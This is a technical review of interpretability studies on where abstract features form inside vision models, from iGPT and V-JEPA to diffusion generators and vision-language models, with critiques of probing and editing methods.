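### Predicting the next pixel

Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Pretraining From Pixels*, took the design of the language model GPT-2 and trained it on images unrolled into long rows of pixels. Their model, iGPT, minimises

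L = −Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)),

the total surprise at each pixel given the pixels before it. The training used low-resolution images without labels, and nothing told the model that the pixels form a two-dimensional grid. A linear probe on its activations still reached 96.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, which beat a convolutional network trained with labels.

The probe did best at a layer before the output. According to OpenAI's *Image GPT*, an article on the same model, feature quality rises sharply over the first layers and then falls mildly. Later models that predict an image piece by piece show a similar pattern. In *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021), a transformer predicts codes that stand for small pieces of the image, and probe accuracy peaked in its middle layers and fell over the last few blocks. In *GIVT* (2023), whose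 model predicts compressed image codes, layers 10 to 20 gave high accuracy on every dataset. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) returned to raw pixels with more computation, and its best probe reached 39.75% at layer 16 of 36.

The 2021 paper compares the first half of its transformer to an encoder, which turns image codes into high-level features, and the second half to a decoder, which turns the features back into codes. This is a plausible reading of the curve, but a linear probe can't confirm it, because accuracy would also fall if the late layers kept the category in a form that is harder to decode linearly.

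### Comparing layers by their neighbours

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared iGPT with three other large models: DINOv2, a supervised vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier. Most of their experiments use no probes. They look at which images each layer places close together, and whether another layer has the same neighbours. Their measure, information imbalance, is

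Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N)·⟨r^B | r^A = 1⟩.

Here A and B are two sets of activations for the same N images. For each image, one finds its nearest neighbour in A and that neighbour's rank among the image's neighbours in B, then averages these ranks over all the images. If the nearest neighbours in A have random ranks in B, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. If every image has the same nearest neighbour in A and B, every rank is 1 and Δ is 2/N, which is almost zero for the 10,000 images that Mahaut and Baroni used.

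In an invented example, six of ten photographs are three pairs of near-duplicates, and the other four show dogs, two on grass and two on snow. Layer B represents only the subject of each photograph, so it places the four dogs together. Layer A also represents the background, so it puts the dogs on grass at one end and the dogs on snow at the other.

| Photographs | Rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A | Rank in A of the nearest neighbour in B |
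|---|---|---|
| Six near-duplicates | 1 each | 1 each |
| Four dogs | 2 each | 9 each |
| Average rank | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Information imbalance | Δ(A → B) = 0.28 | Δ(B → A) = 0.84 |

In layer A, the nearest neighbour of one photograph of a dog on grass is the other photograph of a dog on grass, which still ranks second in layer B. Its nearest neighbour in B happens to be a photograph of a dog on snow, which ranks last in A. Neighbours in A therefore predict neighbours in B much better than the reverse, as expected if A holds all the information in B and more.

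In the real models, layers were generally most similar to layers at similar positions in other models. iGPT was the exception. The information imbalance between any two of its own layers was at most about 0.15, so its neighbourhoods hardly changed from input to output. Other models' layers predicted all of iGPT's layers about equally well. Its middle layers were particularly close to the first five layers of the supervised ViT.

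DINOv2's late layers were the hardest to predict. An early iGPT layer predicted DINOv2's layer 35 with an imbalance of 0.92, hardly better than chance, while a late DINOv2 layer predicted iGPT's layers with an imbalance of 0.6 or less. Mahaut and Baroni conclude that DINOv2 holds more information in its late layers than the other models do.

In ConvNeXt, neighbouring layers were sometimes less similar than layers further apart. Probe accuracy for single ImageNet categories also jumped between layers, in one extreme case from 100% to 50% and back. Each probe was tested on a tenth of ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 images per category, so a few images could cause such a jump. But probes on iGPT and the ViT gave much smoother curves from the same data, so small samples probably aren't the whole explanation.

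### Colours, edges and names

To find out what the images in a neighbourhood have in common, Mahaut and Baroni scored 2,000 images on three low-level properties: how many pixels lie on edges, how warm the colours are, and how rough the texture is. For each property they took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, which gave nine categories. They then counted how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours shared a category with it. If the images were arranged randomly, 15.2% of neighbours would share a category.

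The figure was over 48% in the early layers of all four models. It fell considerably in the late layers of the two classifiers, the ViT and ConvNeXt, which don't need such details once they represent the category. In DINOv2, it stayed close to its early level until the late layers. It rose only in iGPT, reaching 51% in the middle layer before declining slightly.

The average combines properties that behaved differently. iGPT grouped images by colour more strongly than any other model. Its first layers grouped them by edges and texture much less than the other models' did, but both kinds of grouping increased over its layers. So iGPT computes something about edges and texture that isn't prominent in its first layers, which a network that only copied its input would not need to do.

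To test whether neighbouring images were similar in meaning, the researchers used ManyNames, a dataset in which several people named what each photograph shows. They chose 50 images and measured how many names each shared with its neighbours, as a proportion of all the names given to either. If people called one photograph "dog", "puppy" and "animal", and another "dog", "pet" and "animal", the two would share two of four names and score 0.5. The scores rose from early to late layers in DINOv2 and both classifiers, so DINOv2 ended with neighbourhoods organised by both appearance and meaning. iGPT's scores were low throughout, peaking in the middle layers and falling towards the output. Mahaut and Baroni say in their summary that iGPT organises images by semantic category in its middle layers, but the scores fit better with the statement in their discussion that this organisation never becomes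 aligned with human names.

A linear probe could reach 96.3% despite iGPT's incoherent neighbourhoods because probes and nearest-neighbour comparisons measure different things. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for colour, which runs from −10 to 10, and one for category, which is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. A linear probe can ignore the colour and read the category perfectly. But distances between images depend mostly on colour, so a brown dog's nearest neighbour may well be a brown cat. Categories in iGPT's middle layers could likewise be easy to decode but contribute little to the distances.

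Probes also show the decline towards the output. Mahaut and Baroni trained linear probes on three further datasets, including one of food, and found that iGPT began to lose the information the probes needed about halfway through the network, while the other models' probes improved gradually to the end. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) probed one early, one middle and one late layer of several models for kinds of texture, and iGPT was again the only model to peak in the middle.

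Mahaut and Baroni attribute the pattern to the training objective. The next pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels and less on the object's category, so the category is useful partway through the model, but the model must finish with local detail. They didn't intervene on the model, so iGPT might represent categories but make little use of them. Image resolution may also matter, because very small photographs retain little fine structure to organise images by, which could favour colour.

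### Filling in hidden patches

A masked autoencoder has an encoder that processes the visible patches of an image and a decoder that reconstructs the hidden ones, so the encoder's last layer doesn't have to output pixels. Researchers usually discard the decoder after training and study only the encoder. If the second half of iGPT turns features back into pixels, the decoder can do that work in a masked autoencoder, and the encoder's last layer might correspond to iGPT's middle layers.

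The evidence that it does so is mixed. *Teaching Matters* (2023), a comparison of vision transformers trained in different ways, found that reconstruction can produce a meaningful CLS token, even though the training objective assigns that token no role. All the transformers compared also distinguished prominent objects from the background by the early to middle layers. But supervised models had the most meaningful features, with some self-supervised models close behind. As described earlier, nearly half of the labelled neurons in MAE's middle layers were for textures, and a probe trained on MAE's activations could barely identify which patches of a photograph belonged to the same object.

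Fine-tuning can make up for much of this. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) write that pixel prediction often yields features that capture little meaning but are useful once the model is fine-tuned for a task. MAE's success on the same-or-different tasks after fine-tuning fits that description. Neither Lepori and colleagues nor Dorszewski and colleagues compared MAE's features before and after fine-tuning, so their studies don't show how the features change.

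### The case for predicting features

Garrido and colleagues are among the researchers, including Yann LeCun, who think models should predict abstract features of what they can't see instead of its pixels. LeCun proposed a design for this, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022.

Some pixel details are impossible to predict. Suppose a hidden pixel belongs to a leaf in the wind and is equally likely to be dark (0) or bright (1). The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. The model can't reduce this error, so it learns nothing from it alone. Slightly predictable details, such as the exact shade of the next blade of grass, are a bigger problem. A pixel predictor can keep lowering its loss by using capacity to model them, whereas a feature predictor can leave them out of its features.

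V-JEPA applies the idea to video. An encoder f turns a partly masked video V_C into features, and a predictor p estimates the features of the hidden part, V_H. Training minimises

‖p(f(V_C)) − f̄(V_H)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences. The network f̄ has the same design as f, and after each step its weights become a weighted average of their old values and those of f. This arrangement needs some care, because a model that gave every video the same features would have a loss of zero and would represent nothing.

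Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA with a method psychologists use on infants. The model processes two nearly identical videos, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. At each moment, the researchers measure the distance between the features the model predicted for the upcoming frames and the features it computes once it processes those frames. The model passes if this error, called "surprise", is greater for the impossible video, which would happen half the time by chance.

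V-JEPA was right for 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, which uses simulated scenes, 66% in GRASP, and 62% in InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder for video, and two chatbots from 2024 did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA did well with objects that vanish or change shape, but a version tested in more detail was no better than untrained networks at detecting colour changes, objects passing through each other, or faulty collisions.

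The researchers then varied V-JEPA itself. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about 5 points. A model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%, and 128 hours of unique video were enough for over 70% on every property. Training only on short clips of hand movements and similar actions left the model almost at chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in an abstract space is key. But all these variants predicted features rather than pixels, so the experiments don't test that conclusion. They show only that the other factors matter less than one might think. The only evidence on pixels is the comparison with VideoMAEv2, which had different training data.

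### Physics inside pixel predictors

VideoMAEv2's poor score shows that its predictions don't reflect the laws of physics, but it doesn't show what the model's encoder represents. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose abruptly from about 50% to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the layers. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump. In both kinds of model, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

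A model trained to predict pixels can therefore make physical plausibility decodable. The decline in decodability before the output can also occur in models trained to predict features. Joseph and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA 2's last layers adapt to its objective of predicting features, which need not preserve information about individual objects.

Smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 had no reliable transition. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) did find a plateau in the early and middle layers of a 12-layer VideoMAE, with a peak at layer 5. But it defines the plateau relative to the model's best layer, so a plateau can exist at any level of accuracy.

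Joseph and colleagues also used simulated videos of a single rolling ball to study what changes at the transition in V-JEPA 2. The ball's speed was readable from the first layers, but its direction became reliably readable only at the transition. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer version, single patches began to encode the direction. At about the same point, a probe trained on one half of the frame started to work on the other half. The model's representation of direction had become independent of the ball's position, which makes it an abstraction in the sense used here.

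The researchers blocked attention between nearby patches in the layers around the transition to test what produces it. The table shows how well probes did afterwards. The direction score, R², is the share of variation in direction that the probe explains.

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
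| Nearby in both space and time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The intervention in the second row blocks attention over a longer stretch of time than the one in the third, so the two aren't directly comparable. Both hurt judgments about motion far more than recognition of categories, which suggests that local attention at this stage builds the representation of motion. Blocking the same amount of attention in other layers would show whether the choice of layers matters. As with the distance direction in the supervised transformer, the test measures what probes can read, not what the model predicts.

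The direction of motion was also hard to edit. Shifting the activations along one probe's direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target on average, while shifting them along all the probe directions at layer 8 brought the error below half a degree. An engineer could therefore find a single direction from which a probe can decode motion, but adjusting it alone would have almost no effect.

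### Readable by which probe?

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of model using three probes: a linear probe, a small neural network, and a probe with its own attention layers, which can compare different moments of the video. The table shows the results on MVP, a collection of closely matched pairs of videos. A pair is scored as correct only if the probe is right about both videos, so independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time. Both models have 40 layers, and the researchers probed four of them.

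| Model | Linear probe | Small network | Probe with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (features) | 47.9%, layer 40 | 86.3%, layer 40 | 94.4%, layer 40 |
| VideoMAE-v2 (pixels) | 36.0%, layer 20 | 66.4%, layer 20 | 89.9%, layer 30 |

V-JEPA 2 leads the pixel predictor by 20 points with the small network, but by less than 5 with the strongest probe. Most of the information is evidently present in the pixel predictor too, in a form that is harder to decode. The strongest probe could also be computing some of the physics itself, which is a common problem with powerful decoders. Punzo and colleagues checked for this by training the probe on randomised labels, but this tests whether it can memorise, and a probe that computes motion from unprocessed features would still pass.

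The best layers are halfway or three quarters of the way through VideoMAE-v2 and at the very end of V-JEPA 2, which fits the claim that pixel predictors form their abstractions before the output. Joseph and colleagues instead found that V-JEPA 2's performance declines towards the output, but they used different videos, and four layers are too few to locate a peak precisely.

The order changed on a second benchmark, IntPhys2. With the attention probe, the original VideoMAE scored highest at 73.9%, compared with 66.0% for V-JEPA 2. This ranking is unreliable because the test set had only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between training runs of the probe.

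### Which comparisons are controlled

How much of any difference comes from predicting pixels depends on what else differs between the models.

| Comparison | Model size | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| iGPT with DINOv2, ViT and ConvNeXt (Mahaut and Baroni) | 304 million to 1.36 billion parameters | different |
| V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2 (Garrido and colleagues) | not matched | different |
| V-JEPA 2 with VideoMAE-v2 (Joseph and colleagues) | several sizes of each | different |
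| V-JEPA with VideoMAE, second analysis (Punzo and colleagues) | matched | different |
| DINO with MAE (Lepori and colleagues) | matched | 1.28 million images each |

When Punzo and colleagues matched the models' sizes, most differences between V-JEPA and VideoMAE were no longer statistically significant, but the difference on MVP remained significant. The researchers describe what remains as an association with the model family, since the training data still differed.

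Only the last comparison in the table matches both size and amount of data, and the pixel predictor did better in it on both same-or-different tasks. But those scores come after fine-tuning, and unlike V-JEPA, DINO doesn't predict the features of hidden parts. Settling the dispute would require training one design twice on the same videos, once to predict the hidden pixels and once to predict their features, and then probing every layer of both models.

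## Image generators

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, also learns by predicting what it can't see, but noise hides the picture instead of a mask. Training blends a picture x0 with random noise ε,

x_t = (1 − t)·x0 + t·ε,

where t runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend and, in one common version, learns to predict the difference u = ε − x0. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the predicted difference û:

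x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ·û.

The same network runs at every step, so an abstraction has two addresses, a layer and a step. The activations don't carry over from one step to the next. Whatever the network computes at one step can affect later steps only by changing the picture. At first, many pictures fit the noisy input, and the prediction is roughly their average, a blur. The activations behind that blur can be a good deal more specific. (Most of the generators below work on a compressed code of the picture, which a separate autoencoder turns back into pixels at the end.)

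### Distance and objects in Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) examined whether Stable Diffusion v1, a text-to-image model trained without distance labels, represents the layout of the scenes it draws. The first half of its network shrinks the image code to a coarse grid and the second half enlarges it again. The network contains 16 self-attention layers. They generated pictures in 15 steps and trained a separate linear probe for each layer at each step, for a total of 240 probes per property.

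Generated scenes have no true distances to measure, so two other networks supplied the labels. TRACER outlined the main object, and MiDaS estimated relative distance. After discarding pictures that were offensive, corrupted or flat, or had no clear main object, the researchers had 246 left for training and 371 for testing. The labels describe the finished picture, so a probe at step 2 has to predict a layout that is not yet visible.

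The table compares probes on Stable Diffusion with probes on the autoencoder, which processes the same partly cleaned code, and on a copy of the generator with random weights. The object score is the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 when the predicted region A matches the labelled region B exactly. The distance errors are on a relative scale, not in metres.

| Activations | Object, step 5 | Object, step 15 | Distance error, step 5 | Distance error, step 15 |
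|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Random weights (best layer) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first five steps. In one example, the probe outlined the object at step 2, when TRACER found nothing in the decoded picture. That comparison is a little unfair to TRACER, which learned from clean photographs. The autoencoder is the better control because the researchers trained a probe on it. That probe also failed at step 5.

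In the early steps, probes did better on the second half of the network than on the first. At the last step, the distance error was 0.52 to 0.56 in the two self-attention layers before the bottleneck, 0.59 at the bottleneck and 0.47 in the first self-attention layer after it. But the bottleneck has only 8 × 8 positions, which limits the detail of any map a probe can produce from it.

A third control, guessing from position alone, would have been useful here too. Position alone probably wouldn't explain the result, though, since the late probes traced details such as chair legs. The early success is less surprising given that, with the sampler used here, the prompt and the starting noise determine the finished picture and so already contain its layout.

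To test whether the model uses this representation, Chen and colleagues moved the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They then adjusted the activations h until the probe p predicted the moved outline m′, by repeating

h ← h − η·∇_h L(p(h), m′),

where L is the probe's error and η sets the size of each adjustment. The prompt, the starting noise and the model's weights stayed the same. They did this in the self-attention layers of the network's second half during the first five steps, then let the model finish the picture.

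TRACER's outline of the new object matched the moved outline with a median Dice score of 0.69, against 0.46 for its outline of the original object. A similar edit to the distance map, in all self-attention layers during the first three steps, gave a median error of 0.63 against 1.02. These results are much better evidence of causal use than Sanghavi's ablation of a distance direction, because a separate network measured the effect in the finished picture. The edits also show roughly when the representation matters, but not in which layer, because the researchers edited many layers together.

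### Composition before style

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied the same generator without choosing the properties beforehand. They trained sparse autoencoders on three blocks at the start, middle and end of a 50-step process. They named each feature after the objects whose outlines overlapped its activity in generated pictures, then used the names to predict where each object named in a new prompt would appear.

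At the first step, before the model had changed the picture, the predictions from the bottleneck overlapped the final objects with an intersection over union of about 0.26. That is a rough layout at best, and the figure is hard to judge without a baseline such as always marking the centre. The score had levelled off by the middle of the process. The features also became more specific from start to end, as objects that shared a feature grew more alike in meaning and the features themselves grew less alike.

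The researchers then edited the bottleneck in two ways. To move an object, they added its features in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a feature such as "cartoon" everywhere. They counted a style edit as a success if CLIP rated the picture closer to the target than before. The last column shows how much the style edit changed the picture overall.

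| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Style edit succeeded | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

Early edits could move objects, but when they targeted style, they rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Middle edits changed the style and mostly preserved the composition. Final edits altered only fine texture. The 78% success rate is less impressive than it looks because any increase in similarity, however small, counts as a success.

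The stages are harder to compare than the table suggests because the researchers didn't treat them the same way. The strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. A tenfold increase in the middle might only have ruined the pictures, since the edits there already distorted them. The researchers also picked the style features by looking at the middle stage, then used the features with the most similar names at the other two, so a poor match could account for some of the early failures. The result for composition is better supported, because Chen and colleagues also found, with a different method, that late edits can't effectively move an object.

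### Borrowing features from a pretrained encoder

Newer generators often use a transformer in place of Stable Diffusion's shrinking and enlarging network. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) probed one of these, the 28-layer SiT-XL/2, for image categories. Accuracy peaked at layer 20 and then fell quickly, much as iGPT's did towards its output. Even the peak was well below DINOv2's accuracy.

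They suspected that learning such features was what made training slow, so they supplied the features from outside. Their method, REPA, adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_generation − λ·(1/N)·Σ cos(y_n, g(h_n)).

Here y_n is the vector that a frozen DINOv2 computes for patch n of the clean picture, h_n is the generator's token for the same patch of the noisy picture at layer 8, and g is a small network that maps between them. The constant λ weights the second term. The generator must therefore predict from a noisy picture what DINOv2 computes from the clean one.

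With REPA, the model reached an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 training steps, while the same design without it reached 8.3 after 7 million. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The claim that REPA makes training more than 17.5 times faster is based on this comparison, which leaves out the training of DINOv2 on 142 million images.

A sweep over layers, in the 24-layer SiT-L/2 after 400,000 steps, complicates the idea that more readable features mean better pictures:

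| Aligned layer | FID | Probe accuracy at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | – |
| 6 | 10.3 | 66.2% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 68.1% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 68.6% |
| 12 | 11.2 | 69.4% |
| 16 | 12.1 | 71.1% |

Aligning a later layer made categories easier to decode from that layer but made the generated images worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that early alignment leaves the remaining layers free to produce fine detail. In their interpretation, an unaligned generator needs about two thirds of its layers to form semantic features.

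### What later tests of alignment found

*What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) argues that alignment helps because of spatial structure, meaning how the patches of a picture relate to each other, rather than global information about what the picture shows, such as the categories DINOv2 represents. Across 27 encoders, spatial structure predicted the quality of the generated pictures far better than classification accuracy did. If this is right, REPA's success is weaker evidence for the importance of categories than its inventors assumed.

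In *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured which of DINOv2's features an unaligned generator lacks. For each DINOv2 layer, they isolated the part that a linear map can't predict from the layer before, then tried to read that part from the activations of a 12-block SiT. After 400,000 training steps, the best readout recovered about 20% of the variation in what DINOv2's layer 3 adds, but less than 5% of what layers 9 and 12 add. So within that much training, the generator hardly forms DINOv2's most advanced features at any layer, at least in a linear format. *REPA-G* (2026) similarly found that grouping ImageNet pictures by an unaligned SiT's activations gave clusters whose pictures shared no common meaning. Category probes can still do fairly well on such activations, for the same reason they did on iGPT's.

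In 14 short training runs, Wang and colleagues aligned different layers of the two networks. FID improved more in runs that supplied more of what the generator lacked (a rank correlation of 0.92). Alignment helped less when a block already resembled its target more closely. But the researchers couldn't use their measure of what was missing to choose which block to align. For DINOv2's last layer, this gap was almost the same in every block, yet the benefit of alignment more than doubled between blocks 2 and 6.

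*We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed challenge to the idea that abstractions form at a fixed location. The researchers tested how well each layer's activations can be used to match corresponding points in different photographs, such as the same part of two animals. They divide the resulting curve into three phases. In the first, the network separates the picture from the noise and stores both. In the second, it builds a semantic representation of the clean picture, and in the third, it combines that representation with the stored signals to compute its output.

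To test the first phase, they set the feedforward outputs in those layers to zero. The model's prediction error rose from 0.385 to 0.418, but point matching improved. Doing the same to an equal number of layers in the second phase raised the error to 0.426 and made matching worse. The early layers therefore contribute something to the output that isn't needed for the semantic representation. But removing whole outputs is too coarse a test to show by itself that this contribution is stored noise and picture.

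On this account, the semantic representation survives in the residual stream during the third phase, and the curve falls at least partly because the output signal masks it. The first phase is longer when the network has to predict the mixture ε − x0 than when it predicts the noise or the clean picture alone, so "layer 20 of 28" would be specific to one training recipe. Meng and colleagues report that their account predicts a nearly optimal layer for REPA, and that the best layer moves earlier as training goes on.

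Later layers may not make full use of an early layer's features, even when those features are good. REPA discards the translating network g after training. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (Razavi, Leng and Zheng, 2026) keeps it and passes a summary of its output to the later layers as an extra token, although during training the token comes from DINOv2 itself. After 400,000 steps, the model had an FID of 3.25, compared with 7.9 for REPA, and the paper reports a 25-fold speed-up over REPA. This suggests that REPA's later layers were short of semantic information that layer 8 could have provided, although the extra token also gives the model a new way to use that information.

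An added objective can also affect a different layer from the one it is applied to. In *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026), aligning a summary token at block 18 raised the accuracy of category probes on patches by about one point at that block and by ten points at block 20. Another part of the training already took its patch targets from block 20, which may be why the gain was larger there.

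### Reading a concept and editing it

The best steps for reading an image's composition differ from the best steps for editing it. The layout is already partly readable at the first step, and edits work then. It becomes more readable until about the middle of the process and stays that way to the end, but edits stop working. For style, Tinaz and colleagues saw features that seemed to represent it at all three stages, but adding them worked best in the middle.

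The chance to move an object by editing activations is lost, probably because the network receives the partly denoised picture as input at every step. By the middle of the process, that picture already contains the object in its place, so the input works against any edit to the activations. Evidence from another generator, the text-to-image transformer FLUX.1, fits this explanation. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced which earlier features contribute to a given feature in FLUX.1, and found that the contributions came mainly from the prompt at early steps and mainly from the picture so far at later steps.

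Mazur and colleagues also found that when a feature responds to a concept, the features in earlier layers that feed into it can be better targets for editing. When the model kept giving an object its usual colour, editing features chosen by tracing fixed the colour more often than editing the target feature alone, with the same number of edits. Annotators who didn't know which pictures had been edited judged the main experiments. They found their cases by searching about 2,000 features and 150 traces, so the successes don't show how often the method would work on a concept chosen in advance.

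The best place to read from also depends on the probe. In video generators, *Gen4U* (2026) found that linear probes did best at about 60% noise and 70% of the way through the layers, while probes with their own attention did best at about 30% noise and 80% of the way through. The step with the highest probe score is not necessarily the best one for correcting an object's position. In Stable Diffusion, a probe would predict the object's final position more reliably in the middle of the process, but by then these edits could no longer move it.

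## Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes in an image and a question and answers in text. Engineers usually assemble one from three parts. An image encoder, often the vision transformer from CLIP or SigLIP, turns the image into patch tokens. A projector converts each patch token into a vector of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches along with the question and writes an answer. In the widely copied LLaVA family, the projector is a small neural network,

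g(H_l) = W2·σ(W1·H_l),

where H_l stands for the patch tokens at encoder layer l, σ is a nonlinear activation function, and W1 and W2 are learned weights. Layer l is typically the second-to-last, whatever the question. Models that output robot actions often start from the same assembly.

When a vision-language model gives a wrong answer, the encoder may not have formed the abstraction the question needs, or the language model may have failed to use it. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025), a study of visual reasoning, cites research suggesting that the language model is sometimes the cause. In that research, models had trouble with basic shapes and simple visual arithmetic even when the encoder's representations were adequate.

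### Reading a scatter plot

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) used 768 simple scatter plots to look for the part of the model that causes errors in reading charts. Each plot had 1 to 16 points at whole-number positions, each with a unique combination of shape and colour. Three open models, Llama-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B, had to count the points, give the coordinates of one point, find the distance between two, identify the highest or lowest point, and work out the average position. They answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly. Their counting accuracy fell from 100% with one point to zero with sixteen.

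The researchers then used activation patching on the encoders, copying only the patch tokens at the points' locations from one plot to another. At the earliest layer, the answer changed to match the plot the tokens came from in 100% of cases, for every task and model. This result provides little information about the encoder, because the two plots differ only where the points are. Swapping those tokens before the first attention block therefore amounts to replacing the whole image, as the researchers mention in a footnote.

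In the later layers, swapping only the points' patches became less effective compared with swapping the whole layer, while swapping all the other tokens stayed about as effective or became more so. Swapping the whole layer worked better than either. The encoder had evidently spread information about the points over patches that show only background or axes. A monitor that read only the patches covering an object would therefore miss part of what the model represents about it.

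### Where the coordinates get lost

Llama-3.2 and InternVL3 often wrote down the points' coordinates before calculating an answer. When asked to list the coordinates, Llama-3.2 got 91% right on the simplest plots but only 20% on crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision never did better than 60%, and InternVL3 was nearly perfect. Giving Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates improved their answers substantially, so most of their errors came from reading the plot rather than the arithmetic. The exception was Llama-3.2 on distance questions, where it seems to have trouble calculating squares and square roots.

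To test whether the encoder already represented the right coordinates, Tartaglini and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer, one for every combination of shape and colour, and kept 16 of the 64 grid positions for testing. In all three encoders, the probes read the held-out coordinates with 100% accuracy. A probe that had only learned which patch corresponds to which position would fail on the held-out positions. To read (3, 5) correctly, a probe has to combine what it learned from other points at x = 3 and other points at y = 5, so the encoders apparently represent horizontal and vertical position in a reusable form.

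The probes were less accurate in the language models than in the encoders. In Llama-3.2, accuracy jumped after the first layer that receives image information and kept rising, but never reached the encoder's level. In LLaVA-OneVision, it dropped sharply and did not recover, while in InternVL3 it stayed fairly high. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is the transfer of information from the encoder to the language model.

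However, the two sets of probes did not have comparable inputs. In Llama-3.2, an encoder probe had access to all 1,601 patch tokens, about two million numbers per image, while a language-model probe had access only to the question tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, the converted patches also pass through the language model, and the coordinates might still be readable there. "Hand-off" could then mean either that the projector damages the coordinates or that it preserves them but they don't reach the question tokens. Probing the converted patches would distinguish these explanations, which call for different fixes.

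The researchers also suggest that the problem reflects fundamental limits of the design, because fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised average accuracy only to between 78% and 86%. The test included harder questions about correlations, clusters and outliers in plots of up to 128 points. But the models reached 98% to 99% on their training examples, so much of the shortfall is a failure to generalise. On the five original tasks, the fine-tuned InternVL3 averaged 93.7% and counted perfectly. Two proprietary models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported single positions almost perfectly without any fine-tuning. The models whose internals the researchers examined do have the fault, but it probably isn't inherent in combining an encoder with a language model.

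### Stages inside the language model

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, asked what different layers of the language model do with an image once they have it. They showed the model photographs of dogs and always asked whether the image showed an animal, to be answered yes or no. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to read the dog's breed from the last token of the prompt. They then tested the probes on new photographs of the same breeds, after changing the prompt in one of three ways:

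- They changed a word but not the meaning, for example "image" to "picture" or "show" to "feature".
- They replaced "animal" with "plane", so that the correct answer became "no".
- They asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no.

In LLaVA-1.5, changing a word made little difference in the first four layers. It mattered most in the middle layers, where replacing "show" with "feature" cut accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. In later layers, accuracy recovered for rewordings but stayed low when the new word was "plane". When only the answer format changed, accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then fell. Yu and Lee infer four stages from these results.

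| Stage, as Yu and Lee interpret it | LLaVA-1.5 (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the image | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining it with the wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Deciding on the answer | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Preparing the output | 16–32 | 21–28 |

LLaVA-Next closely resembled LLaVA-1.5, even though it has a different version of the Llama language model and four times as many image tokens. Its decision stage was at layers 10 to 15.

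The measurements don't fully support the names of the stages, because a probe can fail on a new wording of the question even when the breed is as readable as before. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, b for the breed (+1 for beagles, −1 for pugs) and q for the wording. The question never changes during training, so q is always 0 and the probe's weight on q doesn't affect its error. If that weight happens to be 2, the probe computes b + 2q and makes no errors in training. But if a new wording sets q to 1, a pug scores −1 + 2 = 1 and the probe classifies it as a beagle.

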